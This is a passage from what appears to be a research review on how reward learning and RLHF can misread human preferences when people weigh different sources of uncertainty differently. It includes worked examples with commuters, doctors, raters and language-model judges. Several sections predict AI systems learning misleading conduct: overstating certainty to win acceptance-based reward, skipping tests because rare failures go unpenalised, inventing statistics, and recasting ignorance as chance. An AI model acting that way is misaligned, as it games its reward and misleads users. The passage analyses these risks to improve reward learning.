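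Bayesian learners, which spread probability over a list of possible explanations, have the same problem. In a simulation in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner's list left out the simulated agent's actual attitude to risk, and the probability of a similar but wrong attitude converged to 1. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes two parts of the error in rewards learned from comparisons. One comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and the other comes from mistaken beliefs in the learner's model about the hidden state of the world. More comparisons reduce the second part only if they also improve that model.

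When the learner estimates the noise along with the utility, the error sometimes moves into the noise estimate. If the sure amount varies, the learner can estimate σ correctly from how quickly the student's choices change as the amount rises, but the prize's utility is still wrong by the same factor. Suppose instead that both options offer the same prize, whose utility the learner already knows to be 1, and the lottery's chance of winning is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The learner expects the student to switch to the lottery at 50%, but she switches at about 69%. If the true σ is 0.05, the best-fitting value is about 0.12, so the learner concludes that she is about two and a half times as erratic as she really is.

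Varying the believed probability makes the mistake easier to detect. The single utility that best fits the five average matching probabilities by least squares is only 1.09 times the true one. But like the bonus for skilled wins, it predicts matching probabilities that are much too low for the least likely score and too high for the most likely one. An analyst who checked the predictions at each probability would notice these errors. Overall accuracy is a less reliable guide. In simulations of repeated choices, *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) found that the model that best predicted new data was not always the one that had generated the choices.

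### A familiar road and an unfamiliar one

The same error can lead to inferring a reward for something the person doesn't care about. Suppose Nadia can take two roads to work. She believes, correctly, that each gives her a 90% chance of arriving on time and the same delay otherwise. Arriving on time is worth €20 more to her than arriving late. She has driven one road for years, and her attitude to it matches her attitude to the temperature in Lyon (a = 0.1, b = 0). The other road is unfamiliar, and her attitude to it matches her attitude to the foreign stock index (a = 0.5, b = 0.1). Arriving on time therefore has a weight of 0.86 on the familiar road and 0.65 on the unfamiliar one.

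If arriving late counts as zero, the roads are worth the following to her:

familiar: 0.86 × 20 = €17.20

unfamiliar: 0.65 × 20 = €13.00

With σ at €3, the gap of €4.20 leads Nadia to take the familiar road on about 80% of mornings. The learner is given σ, the odds and the value of being on time, so it calculates a future value of 0.9 × 20 = €18 for both roads. The only part of Q it can still adjust is r(s,a), the reward for the action itself. It therefore infers that Nadia gets €4.20 more pleasure from driving on the familiar road, although she doesn't care which road she is on.

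Here the learner already knows what the outcomes are worth, so its error is to add a reward instead of multiplying a utility. For each road, the added reward is (m(p) − p) times the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one. The learner could estimate this reward separately for each road from her choices between driving and taking a train that always arrives on time at a known cost. It would find −€0.80 for the familiar road and −€5.00 for the unfamiliar one.

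These rewards predict Nadia's driving well while the odds stay at 90%. If a traffic report confirms that both roads are clear, she would take whichever was faster, but a navigation program using the learned reward would keep her on the familiar road unless the other saved more than €4.20 worth of time. If she values her time at €18 an hour, her trip could take up to 14 minutes longer. On a snowy day when each road gives her only a 10% chance of being on time, she prefers the unfamiliar road by €2.20, because she gives that chance a weight of 0.25 on the unfamiliar road and 0.14 on the familiar one. The program would still recommend the familiar road.

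On a longer trip, the learner's estimate of how much Nadia dislikes a road would also depend on how she mentally divides it. Suppose the unfamiliar road has two stretches, each with a 90% chance of being clear, and she is on time only if both are, which has an 81% chance. If she thinks of the trip as one gamble, its weight is 0.605 and the learner finds a false reward of −€4.10. If she thinks about one stretch at a time, the weight is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42, and the false reward is −€7.75.

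*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for learning how people travel, warns that when a model leaves out relevant features of a situation, the learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints. The false reward for Nadia's road arises similarly, but it absorbs a decision weight, since her beliefs are correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related mistake. People choose a car partly by how well they expect it to age, and standard reward learning can treat that expected future benefit as a reward in itself. The paper shows that this confusion can lead to severe misalignment. Nadia's program likewise treats a road as something she wants for its own sake. Even if a program should respect her preference for familiar uncertainty, this one has wrongly attached that preference to the road, because there is no uncertainty on a clear day.

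### Which wrong models a learner can tolerate

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters which mistakes leave the learned reward usable. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for a learner with unlimited data. A person's behavior comes from her true reward and her actual way of choosing, but the learner picks a reward that would produce the same behavior under the way of choosing it assumes. Skalse and Abate count the learner as robust to a mistake if the learned reward is always equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent under their weaker standard if they have the same best policies, and under their stricter standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

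Even a learner with the correct model cannot pin down the reward completely, a limit that researchers call partial identifiability. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that Boltzmann choices leave room for two changes to the reward:

- *Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds βΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The additions cancel along any path, apart from a term that depends only on where the path starts.
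- *Redistribution* moves reward among the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. For a road with a 50% chance of delay, a reward of 0 whatever happens is equivalent to 100 for arriving on time and −100 for arriving late.

Neither change affects the ranking of policies as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. But if the chance of arriving on time rises to 60%, the first reward for the road still averages 0, while the second now averages 20. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard model can guarantee a reward that works after even a small change in the transition probabilities.

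*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise states that behavior alone identifies the reward only up to a potential. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a constraint to select one reward from each equivalent set. This makes the answer unique, but the answer is the true reward only if the true reward satisfies the constraint. Better data can help more. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that learned rewards transfer if the learner has observed people in environments whose transition probabilities differ enough.

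For a learner that uses the Boltzmann rule, Skalse and Abate's results about wrong models come down to this:

| What the learner has wrong | Guaranteed to find the best policies? | Guaranteed to rank all policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the amount of noise | Yes | Yes |
| The choice rule, though the person's most frequent action is always the best one | Yes | No |
| The transition probabilities | No | No |
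| The discount factor | No | No |

A learner that assumes people always choose the best action tolerates no mistakes. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct transition probabilities would still give a nearly correct reward. Their later paper shows that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and however small the mistake in the probabilities, they can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they call very large.

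These are worst-case results, so a small mistake may do little damage in an ordinary case. Skalse and Abate note that their negative result about slight changes in behavior depends on people who hardly care about anything, and that excluding such people might restore some guarantees. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which wrong models of human choice caused large errors in the learned reward but more accurate models reduced them.

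Skalse and Abate do not analyze source-dependent choice, and they leave prospect theory, which also uses decision weights, to future work. But their conditions for tolerating a wrong choice rule cover any rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen, so we can infer what they imply for source functions. Source dependence fails the stricter standard unless it acts like a change in the amount of noise. It does so only when the same factor applies to all the options in a choice, as when the trips to Rome and Lisbon depend on the same score.

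It generally fails the weaker standard too. If the unfamiliar road saved Nadia €2 in fuel, it would be the better choice under expected utility, but she would still take the familiar road more often, so her most frequent action would not be the best one. If the unfamiliar road saved her €5, she would usually take it, and that choice would meet the standard. A learner that ignores sources is therefore most likely to err when options are close in value or when conditions change.

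Skalse and Abate's results about wrong transition probabilities apply directly only to cases like the familiar road, but the conditions on the choice rule apply to both roads. On the familiar road, Nadia acts exactly like someone who believes she has an 86% chance of being on time. Because her pessimism index for that road is zero, this description still works if her goals change and she wants to be late. On the unfamiliar road, she acts as if the chance of being on time were 65% when she wants to be on time, and as if the chance of being late were 25% when she wants to be late. No single mistaken probability describes both, because these add up to 90% rather than 100%.

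If the reward is very flexible, the learner's fit to the data may not reveal the problem. Skalse and Abate note that for any behavior in which every action has some chance of being chosen, some reward makes the Boltzmann rule produce exactly that behavior. The rule could not fit the choices between Ellsberg's urns earlier because all the bets paid the same prize. If the learner can also assign each urn its own reward, it can fit those choices perfectly by inferring that people like drawing from Urn II.

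### What uncertain decisions reveal

Uncertainty can also make preferences easier to learn. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, demonstrated this for *inverse decision theory*, a method that infers from someone's yes-or-no decisions how bad they consider each kind of mistake. Their main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of missing a real one. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. The doctor should treat whenever

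q ≥ c

An observer who knows q for each patient can therefore infer c from the lowest probability at which the doctor treats. If she treats everyone with at least a 20% chance of a heart attack, she considers missing one four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. When patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and Russell's formula implies that 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The observer needs more decisions if few patients are near the threshold. If every diagnosis is certain, all doctors treat the same patients, and the observer cannot learn c from any number of decisions.

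The method also works for some doctors who make poor use of the evidence. An observer who knows that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate can calculate the probabilities from those two facts and needs about the same number of decisions. If the observer doesn't know which facts the doctor uses, the number needed grows faster as the required precision increases.

All of this depends on what the doctor believes and how she uses those beliefs. Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the doctor and the observer know the true relation between symptoms and heart attacks, and that the doctor minimizes expected cost. They acknowledge that the relation is rarely known in practice and that people may not follow expected utility theory, but leave other models of choice to future work.

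With a source function, the observer can still find the doctor's threshold but will misread it. Suppose that her attitude to her own diagnoses has a = 0.2 and b = 0, and that her true c is 0.2. A heart attack that she considers 12.5% likely has a weight of 0.2 in her decision, so she starts treating at 12.5%. The observer concludes that she considers a missed heart attack seven times as bad as unnecessary treatment, when the true ratio is four. For any source function with the straight-line form, the threshold is

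½ + (c − ½)(1 + b)/(1 − a)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The error disappears when c is one half, because a doctor who considers both mistakes equally bad simply picks the likelier diagnosis. It is largest when one mistake is much worse than the other, which is often the case in medicine.

Laidlaw and Russell suggest using their method to test for unfair treatment, for instance by comparing a doctor's thresholds for patients with and without insurance. Suppose the doctor considers mistakes equally bad for both groups, but knows less about the uninsured patients and has an insensitivity index of 0.25 for them. She would treat them from 10% upward, and the insured patients from 12.5%. The test would correctly detect the different treatment but wrongly attribute it to how much she cares about mistakes in each group.

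### Inferring false beliefs and preferences together

A learner can allow for people having false beliefs. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that compares many possible people, each with their own utilities, beliefs, amount of noise in their choices and bias toward immediate rewards. It calculates how likely each would be to act as the observed person did, and gives more probability to those who fit better.

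In one of their examples, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or she may have avoided the shorter route because it passes a donut store that would have tempted her. The program keeps both explanations. It infers that she probably likes noodles if she was confident that the noodle shop was open, but that her route is otherwise no evidence of whether she does.

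Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's. Seventy-one participants each explained one of two such walks in their own words, and the program's three most likely explanations for each walk matched the participants'. Another 50 saw someone choose a donut store twice and the vegetarian café once, taking the long route that avoids temptation on the café visit. Of these, 54% thought the person preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 59%. A program without a model of temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts. The experiments show that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's, but the walker was imaginary, so there were no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues themselves called for a better standard than human judgment.

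Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, compared learned rewards with a known true reward. They simulated a person who rates a robot's movements on a grid while wrongly believing that its "up" and "down" commands are swapped. Two methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct learned roughly the opposite of the true reward, with errors of 23.3 and 26.7. A method that inferred the reward and the false belief together had an error of 12.2.

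Gong and Zhang also asked 24 people to rate a coffee-fetching robot that was either humanoid or wheeled. People expected the humanoid to be more likely than the wheeled robot to spill coffee while holding an umbrella, though the researchers had made it less likely to. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The joint method recovered this difference in concern, while a version that assumed correct beliefs found the reverse. The evidence is modest, with only 12 people per robot, but it agrees with the simulation.

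Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule out such joint inference, because the theorem concerns an unknown way of turning rewards into behavior, whereas they fix that part and leave only the beliefs and the reward open. They admit that several combinations of beliefs and reward may still fit the behavior, and rely on prior assumptions to choose among them. Their argument helps less with source functions. These are part of how a person turns beliefs and rewards into choices, so a learner would have to assume their general form in advance.

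More recent systems extend joint inference without adding sources. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers another agent's goals and beliefs by inverting a Boltzmann rule, in which actions depend only on the goal, the believed state and the amount of noise. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of which beliefs, goals and other mental variables a model needs to explain someone's behavior, a step researchers used to do by hand. Joint inference is still partly an open problem for groups of agents. *MA-UITD* (2026) estimates beliefs from behavior before inferring rewards, and leaves joint inference to future work.

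A learner that allowed for false beliefs would make a different mistake about Nadia. From her usual mornings, it could infer that she thinks she has an 86% chance of being on time on the familiar road and a 65% chance on the unfamiliar one. It would no longer need a false reward for either road and would correctly predict that she has no preference between them when both are clear. But on snowy days, it would have to infer that she overrates the unfamiliar road, giving it a 25% chance instead of 10%. It might also try to help by telling her that her real chance on an ordinary morning is 90%, which she already knows.

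## Sources of uncertainty in human feedback for language models

Most of the comparisons used to train a language model involve no gamble. A rater who chooses between two birthday poems can read both in full, which leaves her with no uncertainty about them. The same is true when she judges tone, grammar or whether an answer keeps to the length the user asked for. When a rater is sure of everything that matters to a choice, the decision weights are all 0 or 1, and her attitudes toward different sources of uncertainty don't affect what she chooses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Position* that much RLHF data reflects real preferences, but even they accept that it probably does when one answer is clearly better.

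Other features of the task keep the effect small. Both answers are usually to the same question, so their uncertainty often comes from the same source, and under a source function, people never prefer the less likely of two events from one source. Heath and Tversky proposed that people like betting on what they know because they get credit for winning. If so, the effect should be weaker for raters, who may never find out whether the answer they chose was right.

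Source dependence can still distort a reward model when an answer's value depends on something the rater doesn't know, such as whether a claim is true or how an agent's plan will turn out.

### Doubt about whether an answer is correct

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a factual question, exactly one of which is right. She thinks the first has a 90% chance of being right and the second 10%. She values a right answer four units more than a wrong one, where one unit equals the noise σ in the Boltzmann rule. If she followed expected utility, the first answer's advantage would be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 units, and she would choose it 96% of the time.

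If she has Nadia's attitudes, her insensitivity index is 0.1 for a field she knows and 0.5 for one she doesn't. Pessimism doesn't affect her choice, because it lowers the value she assigns to both answers equally. Insensitivity shrinks the first answer's advantage to 2.88 units in the familiar field and 1.6 in the unfamiliar one, so she chooses that answer 95% of the time in the familiar field and 83% in the unfamiliar one.

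A standard reward model ignores both her beliefs and how well she knows the field. It would rank the answers correctly in both cases, but it would give accuracy only a little more than half as much weight in the unfamiliar field as in the familiar one. This becomes a problem when accuracy competes with other qualities. If a friendlier tone is worth two units, a friendly wrong answer would outscore a plain right one in the unfamiliar field but not in the familiar one.

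Ordinary ignorance has the same effect. A rater who thought the first answer only 70% likely to be right, and took that figure at face value, would also choose it 83% of the time. Most people are probably less sure of their judgments in fields they don't know, so much of any weakening in real data would come from belief rather than attitude.

A rater's attitudes can reverse her ranking of two answers when one is a gamble and the other is safe. Suppose a user describes a broken boiler. One answer names the part to replace, which is worth 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 otherwise. The other recommends calling an engineer, which is worth 0.6 either way. A rater who thinks the diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right should prefer the first answer, because its expected value is 0.7. A rater with the same belief but Nadia's attitudes values that answer at 0.68 if she knows about heating and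 at 0.55 if she doesn't, so in the second case she chooses the engineer.

The error reverses direction for unlikely diagnoses. If the diagnosis has a 30% chance of being right and the safe advice is worth 0.33, the rater who knows about heating values the diagnosis at 0.32 and prefers the safe advice, as expected utility requires. The rater who doesn't know about heating values it at 0.35 and prefers the guess. A language model trained on such choices would be too cautious with probable answers and too ready to offer improbable ones in the fields its raters knew least about. These figures illustrate how the error would arise, but they are predictions from invented attitudes and don't measure its size among real raters.

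### Ignorance and chance in the wording of an answer

A language model can attribute its uncertainty to different sources. If asked whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, it might answer "I'm not sure, but probably", which attributes the uncertainty to the speaker's ignorance, or "Delivery times vary, but probably", which attributes it to chance in the world. A rater might take both answers to mean a 70% chance.

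Most of Heath and Tversky's participants preferred betting on tomorrow's share price to betting on yesterday's, which somebody already knew. If the same preference affects how people read answers, raters will favor answers that attribute uncertainty to chance over answers that admit ignorance. The reward model would then learn to score answers lower for admitting ignorance, and the language model would learn to describe its own ignorance as chance. This would mislead users, because someone told that a matter is unpredictable has no reason to look for a better source, whereas they might look for one if told that the model doesn't know.

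In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested whether the source of an AI system's uncertainty affects how much people rely on its advice. In their first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses and could revise each estimate after seeing a simulated AI's price range. Half learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (variation in house prices), and the others learned that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (the AI had seen too few similar houses).

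Holstein and colleagues measured reliance on the AI as how far each person moved toward the middle of its range, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. People relied on the AI less when the range was wider, but the explanation for the range made no significant difference. Reliance fell about one and a half times as steeply with growing knowledge uncertainty as with growing data uncertainty, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

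In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of 16 apartments. Some saw only the AI's range, while others also saw separate ratings of data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, from very low to very high. Average reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the ratings moved 45% of the way toward the AI, and those who didn't moved 48%. Among people who saw the ratings, raising data uncertainty from very low to very high reduced the movement by 27 percentage points, and raising knowledge uncertainty by the same amount reduced it by 24. The effects of the two kinds of uncertainty did not differ significantly at any level, but the experiment was too small to rule out differences of about 15 points.

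*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 240 people predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI system. Mentioning either kind of uncertainty made people rely less on the advice, but mentioning randomness in the data reduced reliance more than mentioning limits in the model's knowledge. This is the opposite of what the share-price bets would suggest and of the weak trend in Holstein's first experiment.

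A difference in reliance need not come from an attitude toward the source of uncertainty. A user may know more than an AI system that has seen too few similar houses, but unpredictable house prices make the user's own estimate less accurate too. A sensible user would therefore discount the advice more when the system lacks knowledge. The participants in the insurance experiment did the reverse, perhaps because they took "randomness in the data" to mean that the data were bad.

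The two categories are also less distinct than they sound. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that popular definitions of them directly contradict each other. Holstein and colleagues note that adding a relevant variable to a model can reduce its aleatoric uncertainty but generally increases its epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a model predicts house prices without information about the view, the view's effect on price looks like random variation. Once the model includes the view, the same uncertainty may come from having seen too few houses with that view.

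In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants who saw explanations of an AI system's uncertainty reported using the sources of that uncertainty to "judge when to trust the system less". These self-reports don't establish how much the information changed their decisions.

The house-price experiments also differ from everyday chatbot use. Participants first took a tutorial on the kind of uncertainty they would see, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed questions about it. A rater who reads "I'm not sure" gets no such training and may respond to the phrase's modesty or lack of authority rather than to the uncertainty it expresses. Testing the prediction about wording therefore requires changing the wording while keeping the rater's belief about the answer the same.

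### When acceptance counts as feedback

A developer might skip raters and treat a user's acceptance of advice as a sign that the advice was good. Holstein's results suggest how this could go wrong. When both kinds of uncertainty were very low, people moved 88% of the way toward the AI's estimate on average. When both were very high, they moved 18% of the way, and at least half of the responses ignored the advice completely. If the reward were equal to this movement, advice given with very low stated uncertainty would earn 0.70 more on average than advice given with very high stated uncertainty. A system in training could therefore earn more reward by stating narrower ranges without becoming more accurate.

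How much users change their estimates after seeing the AI's advice also depends on what they thought beforehand. People whose first estimate was already within the AI's range changed it significantly less, presumably because they saw little need to. A program that treated small changes as rejection would give a low score to advice that confirmed what the user believed.

Holstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which displaying a language model's uncertainty made people rely on it less but improved their performance. A reward based on whether people accept the model's output would penalize this display, even though it helped them.

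Acceptance might also reflect an attitude toward machines as a source. *Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could earn money by relying on financial forecasts from a human analyst or a machine-learning system. The researchers measured beliefs about the forecasts' accuracy separately from attitudes toward ambiguity. These attitudes were similar for both sources, with participants seeking ambiguity and responding too weakly to changes in the chance that a forecast was accurate. But participants were more optimistic about the machine's accuracy, and this optimism predicted greater trust in it.

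A program that attributed these participants' greater trust in the machine to a difference in belief would be roughly right. In the bets on test scores, by contrast, attitudes hid what the students believed. But the program would still need to account for people's weak response to probability. Suppose a user has an insensitivity index of 0.4. If she comes to believe that a system is right 90% of the time instead of 60%, her willingness to rely on it rises by 18 percentage points, not 30, and a program that ignored her insensitivity would underestimate how much she values accuracy. In the experiment, participants with higher insensitivity were less likely to let their beliefs guide their trust, and insensitivity was higher among those who knew more about finance.

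People can also draw different conclusions from the same track record depending on who or what they think produced it. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) analyzed the answers of 810 people recruited online, after dropping the fastest and slowest of the original 900. Each person saw 24 records of eight successes or failures and decided for each whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One of these decisions, chosen at random, paid £0.75 if it was correct. Everyone saw the same records, but one group thought they came from an AI model predicting share prices, another from a human predicting share prices, and the third from dice rolls that counted as successes if they beat a fixed but unknown number.

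| Supposed source | Effect of mostly successes instead of mostly failures | Effect of more successes late in the record instead of early |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | +56.0 points | About zero |
| Human forecaster | +60.8 points | About zero |
| Dice | +29.6 points | −13.6 points |

The figures are average changes in how often people counted on a success. The difference between the AI and the dice was large. The difference between the AI and the human was not significant in a simple comparison, but it was significant in a regression that used every individual decision. After a recent run of successes, people expected the dice to fail, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. They should have counted on the dice more after many successes, because the number to beat is then more likely to be low.

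These choices are clearer evidence of people's beliefs than reliance is. Each person was betting for or against the same outcome, so a constant attitude toward the source should cancel out. The experiment therefore suggests that people's beliefs about identical evidence vary with its supposed source, apart from any difference in decision weights. If raters know or guess whether a person or a machine wrote each answer, the reward model may be fitted as if their different expectations were differences in the text.

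### Good decisions and lucky results

Rating an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions such as editing files or booking travel, is much closer to judging a gamble. Raters see both the agent's decisions and their outcomes, and can judge either.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two models of how people judge clips of an agent's behavior. The usual one, which Christiano's team used, assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Under this model, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is better than not buying one. The alternative is that people prefer the clip with the lower *regret*, which adds up how far each action fell short of the best one available:

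regret = Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a))

V is the value of a state and Q is the value of an action, as in IRL, and the stars mean that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Both are averages over possible outcomes, so buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses.

The partial return and regret models can also disagree when luck plays no part. In one of Knox's examples, a clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but ends before the crash. In another clip, a car avoids such a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has the lower regret.

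Knox and colleagues use a gamble to prove that preferences based on partial return can leave a learner unable to identify the best action. An agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a risky one with equal chances of winning a fixed amount and losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, and the safe one is better if it is worth 9. A rater who always prefers the better result will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so a learner cannot tell which action is best from any number of these comparisons. A rater who judges by regret would prefer the risky clip, whether it wins or loses, when the win is worth 11 and the safe clip when it is worth 9, so a learner could identify the best action from her choices.

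Noise in raters' choices can help the learner. If raters make more mistakes when two results are close in value, how often they choose each one gives information about the size of the difference. The problem is therefore worst when raters are most consistent.

The same could happen with a coding agent. Suppose skipping the tests saves ten minutes and works 95% of the time. Raters who see only the results would prefer the agent that skipped the tests in 95 of 100 comparisons and the careful agent in the other five. If they almost never choose the worse result, the comparisons would look the same whether a failure wasted an hour of work or a month. The reward model could learn that skipping tests is good even when the harm from rare failures far outweighs the time saved.

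Having raters judge decisions instead of results does not help if the learner treats their feedback as judgments of results. In Knox's gamble with a win of 11, a rater who judges by regret is indifferent between the winning and losing clips and prefers both to the safe one. A reward model based on partial returns would score the win and the loss equally, and both above the safe result. It would learn that losing 10 is better than losing nothing, although the rater preferred the losing clip only because gambling was a sensible decision.

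The regret model removes luck from the judgment, but source dependence adds another error because the model still weights every outcome by its probability. Adding 10 to every reward in the gamble makes the win worth 21, the loss 0 and the safe result 10. A rater who dislikes an unfamiliar source of uncertainty, and so gives its 50% chance a weight of 0.45, values the gamble at 9.45 and prefers the safe action. A learner that assumes a weight of 0.5 must conclude that she values the win at less than 20, although she values it at 21.

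Knox and colleagues taught 50 people what each event in a delivery-driving task was worth in dollars, then collected 1,812 of their comparisons between clips of a van moving around a grid. The regret model predicted these choices better than the partial return model did, with average error scores of 0.57 and 0.62 (lower is better; guessing scores 0.69). When the learner had few comparisons, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often. With more, both models led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better.

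But every move in that task had a certain result, so luck never affected how the van did. The data support the view that people consider where a clip starts and ends as well as the rewards within it, but they do not test the lottery-ticket case. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the way researchers ask the question can influence which they judge.

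### What raters expect the agent to do

Regret depends on what happens after the clip, and the regret model assumes that the agent will act perfectly from then on. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* replaces this assumption with the rater's belief about what the agent will do. For example, if an agent can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road, a rater who thinks it drives perfectly will prefer the short one. Training on that preference may then send a clumsy agent over the edge.

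Simulations on a small grid with two cliff squares varied how often the agent made random moves and how often the simulated raters expected it to. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 on average when the raters expected this, but 1.71 when they expected random moves 30% of the time. An agent that moved at random half the time did badly in every case, earning −7.36 when the raters' expectation was correct and −8.45 when they expected no random moves. But an agent that moved at random 10% of the time earned more when the raters expected no random moves (3.11) than when their expectation was correct (1.47).

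The researchers also tested whether changing people's beliefs about a self-driving car would change their preferences. They recruited 259 people and showed some a video of the car driving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and the rest no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster and one more cautious clip in each pair. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. The researchers analyzed only answers given with extremely high confidence.

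People who had seen the crashes had a small but statistically significantly stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. A standard reward model would treat the extra caution as a preference for slow driving, and that learned preference would persist after the car had become safer.

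The change probably came at least partly from beliefs. When asked which skills the car needed to learn, people who had seen the crashes wrote comments that GPT-4, a language model, rated as more negative about the car's safety. But nobody measured how likely participants thought an accident was. The crash video may also have made people give more weight to the same chance of an accident because the car now seemed an unreliable source. The researchers recommend showing raters representative examples of the agent's current behavior. This should correct mistaken beliefs, but it would not necessarily change how much weight people give to a risk they already judge correctly.

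### Language models as judges

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that language models increasingly replace human raters as judges. This would remove human attitudes toward uncertainty from the data only if the models had none of their own.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several open language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on a version of Ellsberg's problem. The models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in unspecified proportions. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a far stronger aversion to ambiguity than is typical in people. One version of Olmo 3 seemed neutral, but its choices turned out to follow the order in which the options appeared.

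When the probabilities were known, models that reasoned before answering made choices close to those the standard theory predicts. Qwen3-4B, the model the researchers studied most closely, gave stated probabilities nearly their proper weight and usually chose the option with the higher expected value. A developer who tested it only on lotteries with known odds would therefore conclude that it handled uncertainty well, and would not see how it behaved when the odds were unknown.

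A model that avoids unknown probabilities might, when used as a judge, favor answers that state definite odds. Suppose a user asks how many new restaurants in their town fail within a year. One answer is "about half", which is a guess, and another is that nobody has good figures, which is true. The judge may prefer the first, and a language model trained on its judgments would then learn to invent statistics.

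The error could be large because a reward model turns consistent choices into large differences in score. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the definite answer would score 0.4 higher if human raters preferred it 60% of the time, and 3.9 higher if an AI judge preferred it 98% of the time. Human raters also disagree with one another, so those who like ambiguity partly offset those who avoid it, whereas a single AI judge treats ambiguity the same way in every comparison.

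This remains a prediction, because Tak and colleagues had the models bet on urns, not grade answers. Ellsberg's problem is famous, so the models may have been repeating the usual human response from their training text. They were also open models released in 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may behave differently. Even in these models, the aversion varied somewhat. When the researchers altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to represent sadness, it chose the known urn less often, but when they told it to act sad, it chose the known urn slightly more often. A judge's attitude to uncertainty may therefore depend on its instructions as well as its training.

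### Inconsistent raters and unrecorded beliefs

Real ratings contain other errors that could be much larger than any effect of source dependence. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored language-model answers or the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

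One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave two differently worded requests for help disabling a reactor's safety systems scores of 100 and 0. A source function cannot explain the first case, because the exchange, its source and its probability of being satisfactory were the same each time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people often have no real opinion about such material, or make one up on the spot from whatever they notice.

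Such errors do not necessarily average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding them would improve a reward model. Source dependence could also push ratings in one direction, but inconsistency is not evidence of it, because a person with a stable source function would give similar answers whenever the same question came up.

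Random inconsistency alone would not prevent researchers from detecting source dependence in a large dataset. Suppose raters choose a risky answer 55% of the time in fields they know and 50% of the time in fields they don't, when they think it is equally likely to be right in both. About 1,600 independent comparisons from each kind of field would usually be enough to detect the difference. It is harder to find comparisons in which raters thought the chances were the same, because a standard comparison records only a prompt, two answers and a choice, not how likely the rater thought each answer was to be right.

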